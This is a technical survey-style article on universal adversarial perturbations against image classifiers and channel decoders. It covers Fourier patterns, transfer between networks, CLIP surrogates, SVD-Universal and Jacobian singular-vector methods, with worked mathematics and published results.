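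Real networks have activation functions, so Tsuzuku and Sato tested the prediction by adding one wave at a time to images and measuring the fooling rate for each frequency. On ImageNet, the networks were most sensitive to middle frequencies and relatively robust to high ones. The universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published also had most of their strength at low and middle frequencies. Changing a single pixel by the maximum amount almost never fooled a network.

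Tsuzuku and Sato then chose one frequency for all four of their ImageNet networks and compared the resulting perturbations with the best of the published 2017 perturbations. The fooling rates below are for an l-infinity budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. The sign pattern replaces every value of the wave with 10 or −10.

| Perturbation | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
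| Random noise | 8.2% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| Single Fourier pattern | 34.6% | 38.7% | 49.7% | 36.8% |
| Sign of the Fourier pattern | 44.1% | 40.1% | 53.3% | 39.5% |
| Best published 2017 perturbation | 45.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% | 56.0% |

With a budget of 20, the single pattern reached between 62% and 76%. The comparison in the table somewhat favors the Fourier patterns, because the 2017 perturbations were made for other networks or other versions of the same ones. Still, a plain wave has a large part of the effect of those perturbations, even though it contains nothing that resembles an object.

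The results on smaller images varied more. On CIFAR-10, single waves with a budget of 10 fooled four networks on 51% to 82% of images. On MNIST, three of the four networks had fooling rates below 0.5% even with a budget of 30. Tsuzuku and Sato also tested a fully connected network, which has no convolutions, and in most cases found no frequencies that it was especially sensitive to. Because this network was trained on the same images, the result is good evidence that the architecture contributes to the sensitivity.

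Waves also avoid the sign problem. Subtracting a wave from an image is the same as adding the same wave shifted by half a period. If a network responds to the wave's strength and largely ignores its position, v and −v will have similar effects. A boundary that bends towards the image on both sides can produce this symmetry, but a single flat boundary cannot. The Fourier patterns may therefore be among the directions in the curved subspace S_c, although Tsuzuku and Sato did not measure curvature.

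Sources disagree somewhat about the frequencies. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) attributes the success of universal perturbations to networks' high sensitivity to high-frequency features, citing later work by Zhang and colleagues. Some of the disagreement may come from how "high-frequency" is defined. Photographs have most of their strength at very low frequencies, so a pattern in the middle of the full range can count as high-frequency compared with a photograph.

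### Perturbations that transfer between networks

If shared directions came only from chance details of one network's training, they would be of little use against another network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether perturbations carry over between networks by computing one for each of six ImageNet networks and testing each one on all six. In the table below, rows show the network used to compute the perturbation, and columns show the network tested. The l-infinity budget is again 10.

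| Computed for | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% | 56.5% | 63.4% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 73.5% | 77.8% | 53.6% | 58.0% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2% | 39.8% | 78.9% | 45.5% | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0% | 45.5% | 50.5% | 84.0% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 93.3% | 74.0% |
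| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 48.4% | 47.4% | 71.8% | 93.7% |

The perturbation for VGG-19 fools every other network on at least 53% of images. Across all 30 pairs of different networks, the fooling rate averages 52% and is never below 39%. Tsuzuku and Sato measured roughly 10% for random noise with the same size limit. Perturbations transfer best between networks with similar designs (VGG-16 with VGG-19, and VGG-F with CaffeNet). All six networks are convolutional and were trained on ImageNet, so the effects of architecture and data can't be separated using this table.

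Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues later compared the curved subspaces S_c of LeNet and NiN on CIFAR-10 using principal angles, which measure how close two subspaces are. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to all the earlier pairs. If the columns of A and B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of AᵀB.

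Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that the first principal angles between the two networks' subspaces were very small. For comparison, the smallest angle between two random 50-dimensional subspaces of the CIFAR-10 image space would be about 75 degrees. The networks therefore share some curved directions almost exactly, though the rest of their subspaces may differ. On ImageNet, VGG-16's boundary also bent towards most of the example images along a direction taken from CaffeNet's S_c.

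A shared direction can nevertheless lead to different classes in different networks. Zhang and colleagues computed a perturbation that made ResNet-152 classify 70% of images as "sea lion". It changed VGG-16's labels on 55% of images, but only 1.6% became "sea lion". A perturbation for VGG-19 moved 45% of images to "sea lion" on the similar VGG-16, but almost none on AlexNet, GoogLeNet or ResNet-152. The networks seem to share a sensitivity to certain patterns, while the label a pattern produces depends more on the individual network. If they shared the features of each class, the target class should have transferred too.

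### Universal perturbations made with CLIP

CLIP models provide a broader test because they learn from pairs of images and captions instead of ImageNet labels. An attacker can use them as surrogates, accessible models that stand in for an unknown target. Huang and colleagues look for a single perturbation that changes each surrogate's internal representation of an image as much as possible. At each step they use only some of the surrogates, favouring those the perturbation has fooled least.

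The results improve with the number of encoders. The table gives the average share of original accuracy that nine unseen CLIP encoders lost under an l-infinity budget of 12.

| Encoders available | Loss on ImageNet | Average loss on eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.2% | 48.4% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 69.2% |
| 32 | 62.8% | 73.6% |
| 64 | 63.4% | 75.6% |

A perturbation made for one encoder apparently relies partly on that encoder's peculiarities, and adding other encoders favors the features they share. The variety of encoders seems to matter more than the rule for choosing among them. With 16 encoders, choosing at random still gave an average loss of 66.9%.

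Transfer also depends on architecture. Perturbations from convolutional CLIP encoders worked poorly on vision transformers, while those from transformers worked on convolutional encoders. This asymmetry is hard to explain by overlap between the networks' sensitive subspaces alone, since the angles between two subspaces are the same in both directions. A perturbation may use only part of its own network's sensitive subspace, and that part may or may not overlap with the other network's.

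The perturbations also show traces of the training data. Many contain shapes that resemble buildings and fragments of text, which become clearer with more encoders. Encoders trained on satellite and aerial images produce patterns that resemble such images. But human impressions can be misleading, because the CLIP encoders associate some of the building-like patterns with unrelated concepts such as cheese.

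In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) used a single CLIP model to attack ordinary classifiers and steer them towards a chosen class. Their method aligns the change that the perturbation causes in CLIP's representation of an image with the difference between CLIP's representations of two texts, the target label and the image's own label. Random rotations, shifts and covered patches during optimisation discourage patterns that work on only one model. For the ImageNet attack, they computed the perturbation from images that excluded the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

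The perturbation moved an average of 67% of images to the target class across 23 ImageNet networks. The average was 77% for ResNets, 63% for standard vision transformers and 41% for Swin, a transformer that processes images in local windows. Target classes can therefore transfer between very different networks. This seems to contradict the "sea lion" result, but Xu and colleagues allowed changes of up to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, over three times as much as Zhang and colleagues, and describe the resulting patterns as largely perceptible. On CIFAR-10, halving the limit to 16 lowered their success rate from 96% to 71%.

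It is also unclear whether universal perturbations transfer better than single-image ones. Xu and colleagues' universal method outperformed three earlier attacks that adapt the perturbation to each image. With the same CLIP surrogate, the best of those attacks moved only 28% of images to the target class. But Park and colleagues found that single-image perturbations transferred better for every class, both from one ResNet-18 to another and from a ResNet-18 to a VGG-16. Their networks learned from the same images and may have shared many features that a universal perturbation does not use. CLIP and an ImageNet classifier probably share fewer such features, and the random transformations in Xu and colleagues' method may also account for part of its advantage.

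## Finding a universal perturbation from a small sample of attack directions

If many images share a few adversarial directions, an attacker should be able to find those directions from a small sample. Consistent with this, the 2017 algorithm by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, to fool GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images.

The algorithm still works much better with more images. With 10,000 images, the fooling rate was 78.9% on GoogLeNet and 77.8% on VGG-19. In a later test that Kamath and colleagues cite, the rate on VGG-19 was only 14% with 64 images.

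### Why a few images can be enough

Suppose, as in the earlier example with a shared component of 0.6, that each attack direction is a unit vector a·e + p, where the unit vector e is the same for every direction and the private parts p are perpendicular to e and to one another. The top singular vector of n such directions is parallel to their sum. In that sum, the shared parts have a combined length of a·n, while the private parts have a combined length of only √(1 − a²)·√n because they are perpendicular. The shared part therefore dominates as n grows. The table gives the component of the top singular vector along e, which is 1 when the two vectors are equal.

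| Shared component a | 10 images | 64 images | 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

In this calculation, the number of images needed depends on the strength of the shared direction, which the first singular value measures, and not on the number of pixels. A few dozen images are enough to find a strong direction, while a weak one requires hundreds or thousands.

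### The SVD-Universal algorithm

Kamath and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called SVD-Universal. It needs an existing attack that perturbs one image at a time, and a small sample of test images:

1. Run the attack on each of the n images to get the perturbations A(x₁), …, A(x_n).
2. Divide each perturbation by its length.
3. Stack the resulting unit vectors in a matrix.
4. Compute the matrix's top singular vector v, which has one entry per pixel value.
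5. Multiply v by the desired length and add the result to every image.

If the attack is DeepFool, the stacked matrix is the transpose of the normal matrix N, and v is N's first left singular vector u₁. The algorithm also works with loss gradients or fast gradient sign directions. Unlike the 2017 algorithm, it attacks each image only once and never checks whether a partly built perturbation already fools the other images. With 64 images, computing the singular vector takes little work because it only requires the 64 × 64 matrix of dot products between the attack directions.

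### A guarantee for the fooling rate

Let M be the average of aaᵀ over the whole distribution of images, where a is an image's attack direction as a unit vector. Its largest eigenvalue λ is the average squared component of an attack direction along v, so it is the captured share s₁ for the whole distribution instead of a sample. Let F be the fooling rate of the original attack and b the length of its longest perturbation. Kamath and colleagues assume that any perturbation whose component along a is at least as long as A(x) also fools the network, which is true if the boundary is flat or bends towards the image. For any δ between 0 and √λ, they prove that a perturbation of length b/δ along v satisfies

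fooling rate ≥ F − (1 − λ)/(1 − δ²)

The proof is short:

1. Call an image aligned if its attack direction has a component of at least δ along v, in either sense.
2. By the same inequality as for viable subspaces, with a single direction, the share of aligned images is at least (λ − δ²)/(1 − δ²).
3. For an aligned image, a step of length b/δ along v or −v has a component of at least b along the attack direction, which is enough to cross the boundary.
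4. The original attack fails on a share 1 − F of images, and the bound subtracts all of these.

The following guarantees assume that the original attack fools every image.

| λ | Guarantee at length 2b | Guarantee at length 5b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 93% | 95% |
| 0.8 | 73% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 48% |
| 0.36 | 15% | 33% |
| 0.1 | none | 6% |

The guarantee stays below λ no matter how long the perturbation is, so it is weak unless λ is close to 1. It is also pessimistic. In the linear example where every image crosses into the same class, λ is only about 0.5, yet one fixed vector of moderate length fools nearly every image. The length b makes the guarantee more pessimistic still, because one image far from the boundary can make b large.

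The sign in the theorem's perturbation, ±(b/δ)v, can also depend on the image. The third step of the proof uses the absolute value of the component, so some images may need v and others −v. The theorem therefore guarantees a universal direction but not a universal perturbation. If the sign is fixed, the better of v and −v still fools at least half of the guaranteed images. This halves every figure in the table, so the guarantee can never exceed 50%, even when λ is 1. A singular vector has no preferred sign, so a practical attack should try both signs on the sample.

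### How many images the theorem requires

A second theorem concerns the error from using a sample. It depends on the intrinsic dimension r, which here equals 1/λ. Let M̃ be the average of aaᵀ over m sampled images, and let ṽ be its top eigenvector. Kamath and colleagues show that a sample of order

m ≈ (1/ε²) r log d

is enough for ṽ to be within a distance of about ε/γ of v, where γλ is the gap between the first and second eigenvalues of M. The result holds with constant probability, and a somewhat larger sample makes failure as unlikely as desired.

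The proof combines two standard results. A covariance estimate shows that a sample of this size makes M̃ differ from M by at most ελ in spectral norm, which measures the largest effect of the difference on any unit vector. The Davis–Kahan theorem then limits how far this error can turn the top eigenvector. If θ is the angle between v and ṽ,

sin θ ≤ 2‖M̃ − M‖/(γλ) ≤ 2ε/γ

A fast-falling spectrum reduces the sample needed by making r small. If the attack directions on ImageNet were unrelated and spread equally over all dimensions, r would be 150,528 and r log d would be about 1.8 million. If λ is 0.5, r is 2 and r log d is about 24. With ε = 0.3 and the unknown constant in the formula taken as 1, the sample is then about 265 images. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments needed fewer images than the theory suggests.

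When the gap between the top two eigenvalues is small, a small sampling error can turn the top eigenvector a long way. Suppose that M has eigenvalues of 0.30 and 0.10 along two perpendicular axes, and that sampling adds an error of 0.02 to the off-diagonal entries. The top eigenvector turns by about 6 degrees. If the eigenvalues are 0.30 and 0.29, the same error turns it by 38 degrees. If they are equal, every direction in the plane is a top eigenvector of M, and the sampling error alone determines which one the sample gives.

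The gap seems necessary for recovering a particular vector, but not for finding an effective one. When the two eigenvalues are nearly equal, the attack directions have almost the same average squared component along every direction in the plane of the two eigenvectors. More generally, the covariance estimate alone implies that their average squared component along ṽ is at least (1 − 2ε)λ over the whole distribution. The proof of the first theorem works for any vector with a known average squared component, so its guarantee also applies to ṽ with (1 − 2ε)λ in place of λ. This argument is not in the paper.

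### Results with 64 images

Kamath and colleagues tested SVD-Universal on the ImageNet validation set, using 64 images to compute each vector. They also ran the 2017 algorithm on the same 64 images and scaled its result to the same lengths. The percentages in the column headings are shares of the average image norm, which they give as 450.

| Network | Source of the vector | Norm 18 (4%) | Norm 32 (7.1%) | Norm 64 (14.2%) |
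|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Gradient | 12% | 19% | 34% |
| | Fast gradient sign | 10% | 17% | 31% |
| | DeepFool | 12% | 20% | 37% |
| | 2017 algorithm | 11% | 20% | 36% |
| VGG-19 | Gradient | 13% | 21% | 38% |
| | Fast gradient sign | 10% | 17% | 30% |
| | DeepFool | 11% | 19% | 33% |
| | 2017 algorithm | 11% | 19% | 31% |
| ResNet-50 | Gradient | 10% | 16% | 28% |
| | Fast gradient sign | 9% | 14% | 24% |
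| | DeepFool | 10% | 17% | 29% |
| | 2017 algorithm | 9% | 16% | 28% |

One singular vector does about as well as the 2017 algorithm when both use the same 64 images. The comparison may slightly disadvantage the 2017 algorithm, which normally searches for a perturbation within a size limit instead of rescaling one afterwards. The fast gradient sign vectors are the weakest on all three networks. The Jacobian method in Khrulkov and Oseledets' *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) does better with 64 images, with fooling rates of 44% to 60% on these networks.

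The norms in the table are hard to compare with those in other papers because their scale is unclear. Kamath and colleagues describe their pixel values as lying between 0 and 1, but an image with 150,528 such values cannot have a norm above 388, and the average they report is 450. That average does fit images normalised in the usual way for these networks, by subtracting an average colour and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.225. If the norms were measured after this step, a norm of 32 is about 1,840 on the 0 to 255 scale, close to the 2017 limit of 2,000. The DeepFool singular vector at that norm fools VGG-16 on 20% of images, while the 2017 algorithm reached 90.3% using 10,000 images.

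Using more images barely improves SVD-Universal. Vectors from 64 images performed as well as those from 128 or 1,024, and on CIFAR-10, whose spectra fall quickly, 100 images did about as well as 10,000. We would expect this in the simple model with one shared direction if the shared component is strong. If it were only 0.1, going from 64 to 1,024 images would raise the vector's component along e from 0.63 to 0.95, which should noticeably improve the fooling rate.

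Sampling error therefore probably doesn't explain the gap between 20% and 90%. The limit seems to come from using a single direction computed from unperturbed images. The 2017 algorithm runs DeepFool again from x + v, so it can correct the perturbation for images that v has not yet fooled, and it can combine many directions. Thousands of images improve that search much more than they improve the estimate of the top singular vector.

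### Singular vectors and the average gradient

The top singular vector is not always the best perturbation when its sign must be the same for every image. Choi and Farnia (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Directions*, compare this problem with the one where the sign can vary between images, treating the loss as linear near each image. If g_i is the loss gradient at image i, adding v to every image raises the average loss by v·ḡ, where ḡ is the average of the g_i. The best v of a given length therefore points in the direction of ḡ.

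Now let each image i have its own multiple τ_i of v, with a penalty of (c/2)τ_i² to keep the multiples small. The best multiple is v·g_i/c, which gives a gain of (v·g_i)²/(2c). The unit vector with the largest average gain is the top singular vector of the matrix of gradients. Squaring removes the sign, so gradients that point in opposite directions count equally.

For example, suppose 60% of attack directions lie along one axis, half in each direction along it, and the other 40% point the same way along a second, perpendicular axis. The top singular vector lies along the first axis, but it helps on only 30% of images when its sign is fixed. A vector along the second axis, where the average attack direction points, helps on 40%.

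In practice, fixing the sign lowered Choi and Farnia's fooling rates only slightly. For each of six ImageNet networks, they computed one direction from unnormalised gradients and tested perturbations along it with a maximum length of 10% of the average image norm. The fooling rates were 90.0% to 96.7% when each image could have its own sign and size, and 87.2% to 93.6% when every image had the same sign and size. A fixed perturbation found by gradient ascent on the average loss reached only 56.3% to 79.8%. Rates far above 50% with a fixed sign suggest that the gradients mostly agree in sign, or that a step either way along the direction often reaches a boundary.

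These rates are much higher than those of Kamath and colleagues, who reached at most 38% on VGG-19 at 14.2% of the average norm, compared with 92.2% here at 10%. Sample size probably doesn't explain the gap, since Kamath and colleagues gained nothing from using 1,024 images. Choi and Farnia kept the gradients at full length, which gives more weight to images where the loss is steep, and the two groups also used different trained networks. Neither group tested which of these differences matters.

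Choi and Farnia report that the gradient matrix always had a unique top singular value. This only weakly supports the gap in the sample-size theorem, because the size of the gap matters and two singular values computed from real data are almost never exactly equal.

### The same method against channel decoders

A channel decoder recovers a transmitted message from a signal corrupted by noise. In *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026) attacked two transformer-based decoders, ECCT and CrossMPT. One of their attacks, UAP-PCA, follows Choi and Farnia. It collects loss gradients from 50 batches of received signals, finds their top principal direction, scales it to a fixed length and adds it to every signal.

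In all 24 combinations of decoder, code and noise level, UAP-PCA caused more decoding failures than a universal perturbation from gradient ascent. For CrossMPT with one short code at the lowest noise level, the failure rates were as follows.

| Perturbation | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 50,000 |
| Random | 1 in 9,800 |
| Universal, from gradient ascent | 1 in 640 |
| Universal, UAP-PCA | 1 in 340 |
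| Computed for each signal separately | 1 in 26 |

Lei and colleagues report limiting these perturbations to 0.1% of the length of the received signal, but the channel noise in this test is already about 45% as long as the signal. A random perturbation of 0.1% should hardly matter, yet it made failures five times as common. The perturbations may have been larger than stated, so the ranking of the attacks is more reliable than the claim that tiny perturbations are enough to cause failures.

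UAP-PCA relies on shared gradient directions, and Lei and colleagues give it a sample-size theorem much like that of Kamath and colleagues. The proof again combines a matrix estimate with the Davis–Kahan theorem, and the theorem assumes a gap between the first and second eigenvalues. Lei and colleagues do not measure this gap or publish the spectrum. Their derivation of the principal direction also lets the perturbation's sign and size vary between signals, whereas the attack keeps both fixed. Their experiment shows that a leading gradient direction can work outside image classification, but it does not show how concentrated the gradients are.

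### Generalising through better optimisation

DM-UAP, the 2025 method of Zhang, Xu and colleagues, improves generalisation without using singular vectors. Most methods optimise a perturbation against one trained network and one fixed set of images. DM-UAP alters the network and the images during optimisation to keep the loss low, while optimising the perturbation to raise it. A perturbation that works against these harder cases should depend less on details of the sample. Shared directions may still explain why such a perturbation exists, but the method does not measure or use the singular value spectrum.

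Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Fixed Optimization Constraint and Ensured High-probability Transferability*, use stability to study generalisation. They define the transferability gap as the expected difference between a perturbation's average loss on the images used to compute it and its average loss on unseen images. An algorithm is stable if replacing one image in the sample barely changes the perturbation it computes. They prove that when the attacker has the target network itself, the gap is at most the expected value of their stability measure, which is smaller for more stable algorithms.

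Their analysis also identifies a problem with clipping. Many implementations limit the perturbation's norm and also clip each perturbed image to the valid pixel range. If the algorithm carries the clipped perturbation forward to the next image and converges, the result must keep every image in the sample within that range. If a pixel is black in one image and white in another, the perturbation can neither darken nor brighten it, so it must be zero there. With enough images, this can happen at every pixel. The 2017 algorithm as published limits only the norm of v, so the problem concerns implementations that also clip pixel values.

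Jin and colleagues replace the separate limits with their average. For a pixel that is black in 10% of images and mid-grey in the rest, a budget of 10 then allows changes from −9 to 10. Their algorithm also adds random noise at each step. They prove that the algorithm's stability bound falls exponentially at first during the optimisation, then rises slowly to at most a fixed constant.

The stability argument uses no property of the boundary normals. It can explain why a perturbation performs about as well on new images as on the sample, but a small transferability gap does not imply a high fooling rate. A zero perturbation, for example, has no gap and fools the classifier on no images. The existence of an effective perturbation within the budget needs a separate explanation, such as shared normals or curvature.

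## Universal perturbations from Jacobian singular vectors

SVD-Universal takes one direction per image from an existing attack. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets instead choose a hidden layer, one between the pixels and the class scores, and look for the perturbation that changes the layer's output most on a small batch of images. They expect this change to carry through the later layers and alter the predicted label. Their method requires no existing attack, no labels and no search for the decision boundary.

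### The optimisation problem

Let f(x) be the list of m values that the chosen layer outputs for image x. The Jacobian J(x) is the m × d matrix of derivatives of these values with respect to the pixels. For a small perturbation v,

f(x + v) − f(x) ≈ J(x)v

The (p,q)-singular vector of a matrix A is the vector v that maximises ‖Av‖_q subject to ‖v‖_p = 1, and the maximum is the (p,q)-singular value. Choosing p = ∞ limits the largest pixel change. Choosing q = 1 adds up the sizes of all the changes in the layer, while a large q counts mostly the biggest ones. With p = q = 2, these are the ordinary singular vector and singular value. Doubling v doubles ‖Av‖_q, so an attacker can solve the problem once and then scale v to any norm budget.

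For a universal perturbation, Khrulkov and Oseledets stack the Jacobians at b images in one tall matrix with bm rows. The q-th power of its stretch is the sum over the images:

‖Jv‖_q^q = ‖J(x₁)v‖_q^q + … + ‖J(x_b)v‖_q^q

The vectors v and −v give the same value, so this method has the same sign problem as SVD-Universal.

The fast gradient sign method is a special case. If the "layer" is the training loss and the batch is one image, the Jacobian is a single row, and the best v with p = ∞ is the sign of the gradient. (The paper states this for p = 1, which appears to be a slip.)

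### How the stacked Jacobian relates to N

The stacked Jacobian is nearly the same matrix as N if each image contributes one row instead of m. Suppose f(x) is the gap between the image's highest class score and the score of the class across its nearest boundary. The Jacobian is then the gradient g_i of this gap. If the gap is linear between the image and the boundary, g_i is parallel to the boundary normal n_i, and stacking the rows gives

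G = DNᵀ

where D is a diagonal matrix with entries −‖g_i‖. With p = q = 2, the top singular vector of G maximises the sum of ‖g_i‖²(n_i·v)², while the top left singular vector of N maximises the sum of (n_i·v)². The only difference is that images with steep gradients count for more in G. Dividing each row by its length removes this difference and gives SVD-Universal.

A real hidden layer contributes many more rows. The first pooling layer of VGG-19 has 802,816 outputs, so each image adds that many rows. These rows describe everything the layer responds to, including features that don't affect the label.

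### The generalised power method

The mathematician David Boyd published an iterative method for (p,q)-singular vectors in 1974. It has a simple derivation, which Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, also use. For any vector z, ‖z‖_q is the largest value of y·z over vectors y with ‖y‖_{q*} = 1, where 1/q + 1/q* = 1. Maximising ‖Av‖_q is therefore the same as maximising y·Av over both v and y. The method improves one of them at a time. It uses the function ψ_r, which raises the absolute value of every entry to the power r − 1 and keeps its sign:

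1. Start with a random v and scale it so that ‖v‖_p = 1.
2. Compute z = Av.
3. Set y = ψ_q(z). Apart from its length, this is the best y for the current v.
4. Compute w = Aᵀy.
5. Replace v with ψ_{p*}(w), where 1/p + 1/p* = 1. Apart from its length, this is the best v for the current y.
6. Scale v so that ‖v‖_p = 1.
7. Repeat from step 2 until ‖Av‖_q stops rising.

When p = q = 2, the functions in steps 3 and 5 change nothing, and the method becomes power iteration on AᵀA. When p = ∞, p* is 1 and step 5 keeps only the signs of w. Every pixel value then changes by the full budget, up or down, except where w is zero.

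The value of ‖Av‖_q never falls from one round to the next, but it may settle below the maximum. Gautier, Hein and Tudisco (2020) explain in *Computing the norm of nonnegative matrices and the log-Sobolev constant* that finding the maximum for a general matrix is NP-hard whenever p is larger than q, so a fast exact algorithm probably does not exist. They prove that the power method reaches the maximum for certain non-negative matrices. *Approximating q → p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* (2025) also requires non-negative entries. Jacobians of neural networks have entries of both signs, so these guarantees do not apply to them.

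### Multiplying by a matrix too large to store

For 64 images and the first pooling layer of VGG-19, the stacked Jacobian has about 7.7 trillion entries and would take up roughly 30 TB. The power method never needs the entries themselves, only the products Jv and Jᵀu. Automatic differentiation, which deep-learning software uses to calculate gradients, can supply both:

- **Jᵀu:** Hold u fixed and compute the single number u·f(x). Its gradient with respect to the pixels is Jᵀu.
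- **Jv:** Treat Jᵀu as a function of u and take its dot product with v. The result equals u·(Jv), which is linear in u, so its gradient with respect to u is Jv.

For a batch, the software calculates J(x_j)v separately for each image. For the transpose, it sums the products J(x_j)ᵀu_j. Khrulkov and Oseledets call this batch version the stochastic power method. They found that switching to different images between rounds hardly affected the fooling rate.

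Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, point out that these products correspond to forward and backward passes through the network. They prove that, for a single image, an ordinary gradient attack that pushes the network's class scores away from their original values approaches the power method as its steps become very large. The proof requires the network to be exactly linear within the norm budget.

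### Two iterations by hand

Consider a layer with two inputs and two outputs, f(x) = (3x₁ − x₂, x₁x₂), at the point x = (2, 1). The derivatives there give the Jacobian

J = [3 −1; 1 2]

where the semicolon separates the rows. For any u = (u₁, u₂), the gradient of u·f(x) is (3u₁ + u₂, −u₁ + 2u₂), which is Jᵀu. With v = (1, 0), the dot product of this vector with v is 3u₁ + u₂. Its gradient with respect to u is (3, 1), which is Jv.

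With p = ∞ and q = 2, step 3 leaves z unchanged and step 5 takes the sign of each entry. The first two iterations from v = (1, 0) are as follows.

| Iteration | v | Jv | Length of Jv | Jᵀ(Jv) | New v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | 3.16 | (10, −1) | (1, −1) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (4, −1) | 4.12 | (11, −6) | (1, −1) |

The second iteration returns the same vector, so the method has converged. The result is the true maximum, since the only other candidate, apart from sign, is (1, 1), which gives Jv a smaller length of 3.61.

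Starting from (1, 1) gives a worse answer. Here Jv is (2, 3) and Jᵀ(Jv) is (9, 4), whose signs are again (1, 1), so the method stops immediately at a stretch of 3.61 instead of 4.12. With 150,528 pixel values there are 2^150,528 sign patterns, so an attacker cannot check them all. Finding the exact maximum may not matter much, because a vector with a slightly smaller stretch could fool just as many images.

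### Results with 64 images

Khrulkov and Oseledets used p = ∞ in their main experiments, with q = 10 as a smoother substitute for q = ∞. They computed every perturbation from the same 64 images, scaled it to an l-infinity norm of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, and tested it on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The paper tabulates results for the following layers.

| Network | Layer | Singular value | Fooling rate |
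|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | block2_pool | 1,166 | 52% |
| | block3_conv1 | 2,200 | 39% |
| | block3_conv2 | 3,147 | 50% |
| | block3_conv3 | 6,283 | 50% |
| VGG-19 | block2_pool | 785 | 60% |
| | block3_conv1 | 1,275 | 33% |
| | block3_conv2 | 1,601 | 50% |
| | block3_conv3 | 3,064 | 52% |
| ResNet50 | conv1 | 60 | 44% |
| | res3c_branch2a | 19 | 35% |
| | bn5a_branch2c | 139 | 34% |
| | activation_8 | 16 | 34% |

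On VGG-19, 16 images were enough for a fooling rate of 56%, and adding more made little difference. Setting q to about 5 worked best for that network and raised the rate to roughly 63%. Larger values of q produced clearer edge-like patterns. Some of these resemble published images that strongly activate the edge detectors in GoogLeNet's first layer, and Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that the perturbations work by adding false edges.

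The Jacobian method had a large advantage over the 2017 algorithm when the sample was small. Using 128 images, the 2017 algorithm took roughly 10 minutes and fooled VGG-19 on about 20% of images. The Jacobian method reached about 60% using 32 images, in an estimated one minute on the same hardware. Khrulkov and Oseledets estimate that the 2017 algorithm would need around 3,000 images to match this.

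The 2017 algorithm also did poorly with small samples in later tests. Zhang and colleagues tested it against DM-UAP on VGG-19 with 500 images, and it reached only 26.1%. DM-UAP reached 96.6% with the same images, far above the Jacobian method's 63%. The Jacobian method was therefore efficient for its time, but newer attacks do better when a few hundred images are available. These figures do not show which is better with 16 or 64 images.

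The perturbations also transferred between networks. In the next table, rows show the network used to compute the perturbation and columns the network tested.

| Computed for | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 52% | 48% | 41% |
| VGG-19 | 60% | 60% | 47% |
| ResNet50 | 39% | 38% | 44% |

The perturbation computed for VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 and ResNet50 more often than their own perturbations did. Khrulkov and Oseledets attribute the transfer to low-level patterns, such as edges, that all three networks detect. The result also suggests that disturbing a network's own layer as much as possible is not the best way to fool the network.

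### The singular value as a measure of vulnerability

Khrulkov and Oseledets propose using the singular value to measure a network's robustness without running an attack, with a large value indicating vulnerability. They also suggest penalising large values during training. Their results provide only limited support.

Within a network, the singular value does not predict which layer gives the best perturbation. Of the layers tabulated for each VGG network, the one with the smallest value has the highest fooling rate. In ResNet50, the layer with the largest value is tied for the lowest rate.

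The comparison between networks is somewhat better. ResNet50 has much smaller singular values than the VGG networks and is harder to fool. But the paper's text puts VGG-19 above VGG-16, while in the tables all four VGG-16 values are 1.5 to 2.1 times the corresponding VGG-19 values. If the tables are right, ranking these two networks by the singular values of the listed layers gives the wrong order. With only three networks, a rough agreement could be chance.

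A more basic problem is that the singular value depends on the scale of the layer's activations. Suppose we multiply the weights and biases of one ReLU layer by 10 and divide the weights of the next layer by 10. The network gives the same answer for every image, so its vulnerability is unchanged, but the singular value of the scaled-up layer is 10 times as large. A useful measure would have to compare the change in a layer with the size of change needed to alter the label.

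### Why the label may stay the same

A perturbation can change a hidden layer a lot without changing the label, because the later layers may be insensitive to that change. For example, a network might have two inputs, hidden values h₁ = 10x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and a label given by the sign of h₂. The top singular vector with p = q = 2 is (1, 0), since it changes the hidden layer 10 times as much as (0, 1) does. But moving along (1, 0) never changes the label, because the boundary normal is (0, 1), the direction the method ranks last.

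Let c be the gradient of the score gap with respect to the hidden values. By the chain rule, the boundary normal is parallel to Jᵀc, and a small perturbation v changes the score gap by about c·(Jv). The method maximises the size of Jv regardless of its angle with c. In a layer with 400,000 values, the cosine of this angle would typically be about 0.0016 if Jv and c were unrelated.

In trained networks, perturbations that greatly disturb a hidden layer often seem to help fool the classifier too. Roth and colleagues computed all the singular vectors of the last hidden layer's Jacobian for 200 CIFAR-10 test images. Ordinary single-image attacks aligned strongly with the leading singular vectors and less with the later ones. The attacks showed no such alignment with the singular vectors of a random network. This evidence covers only single images and the last hidden layer, not the early layers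 that work best for universal perturbations.

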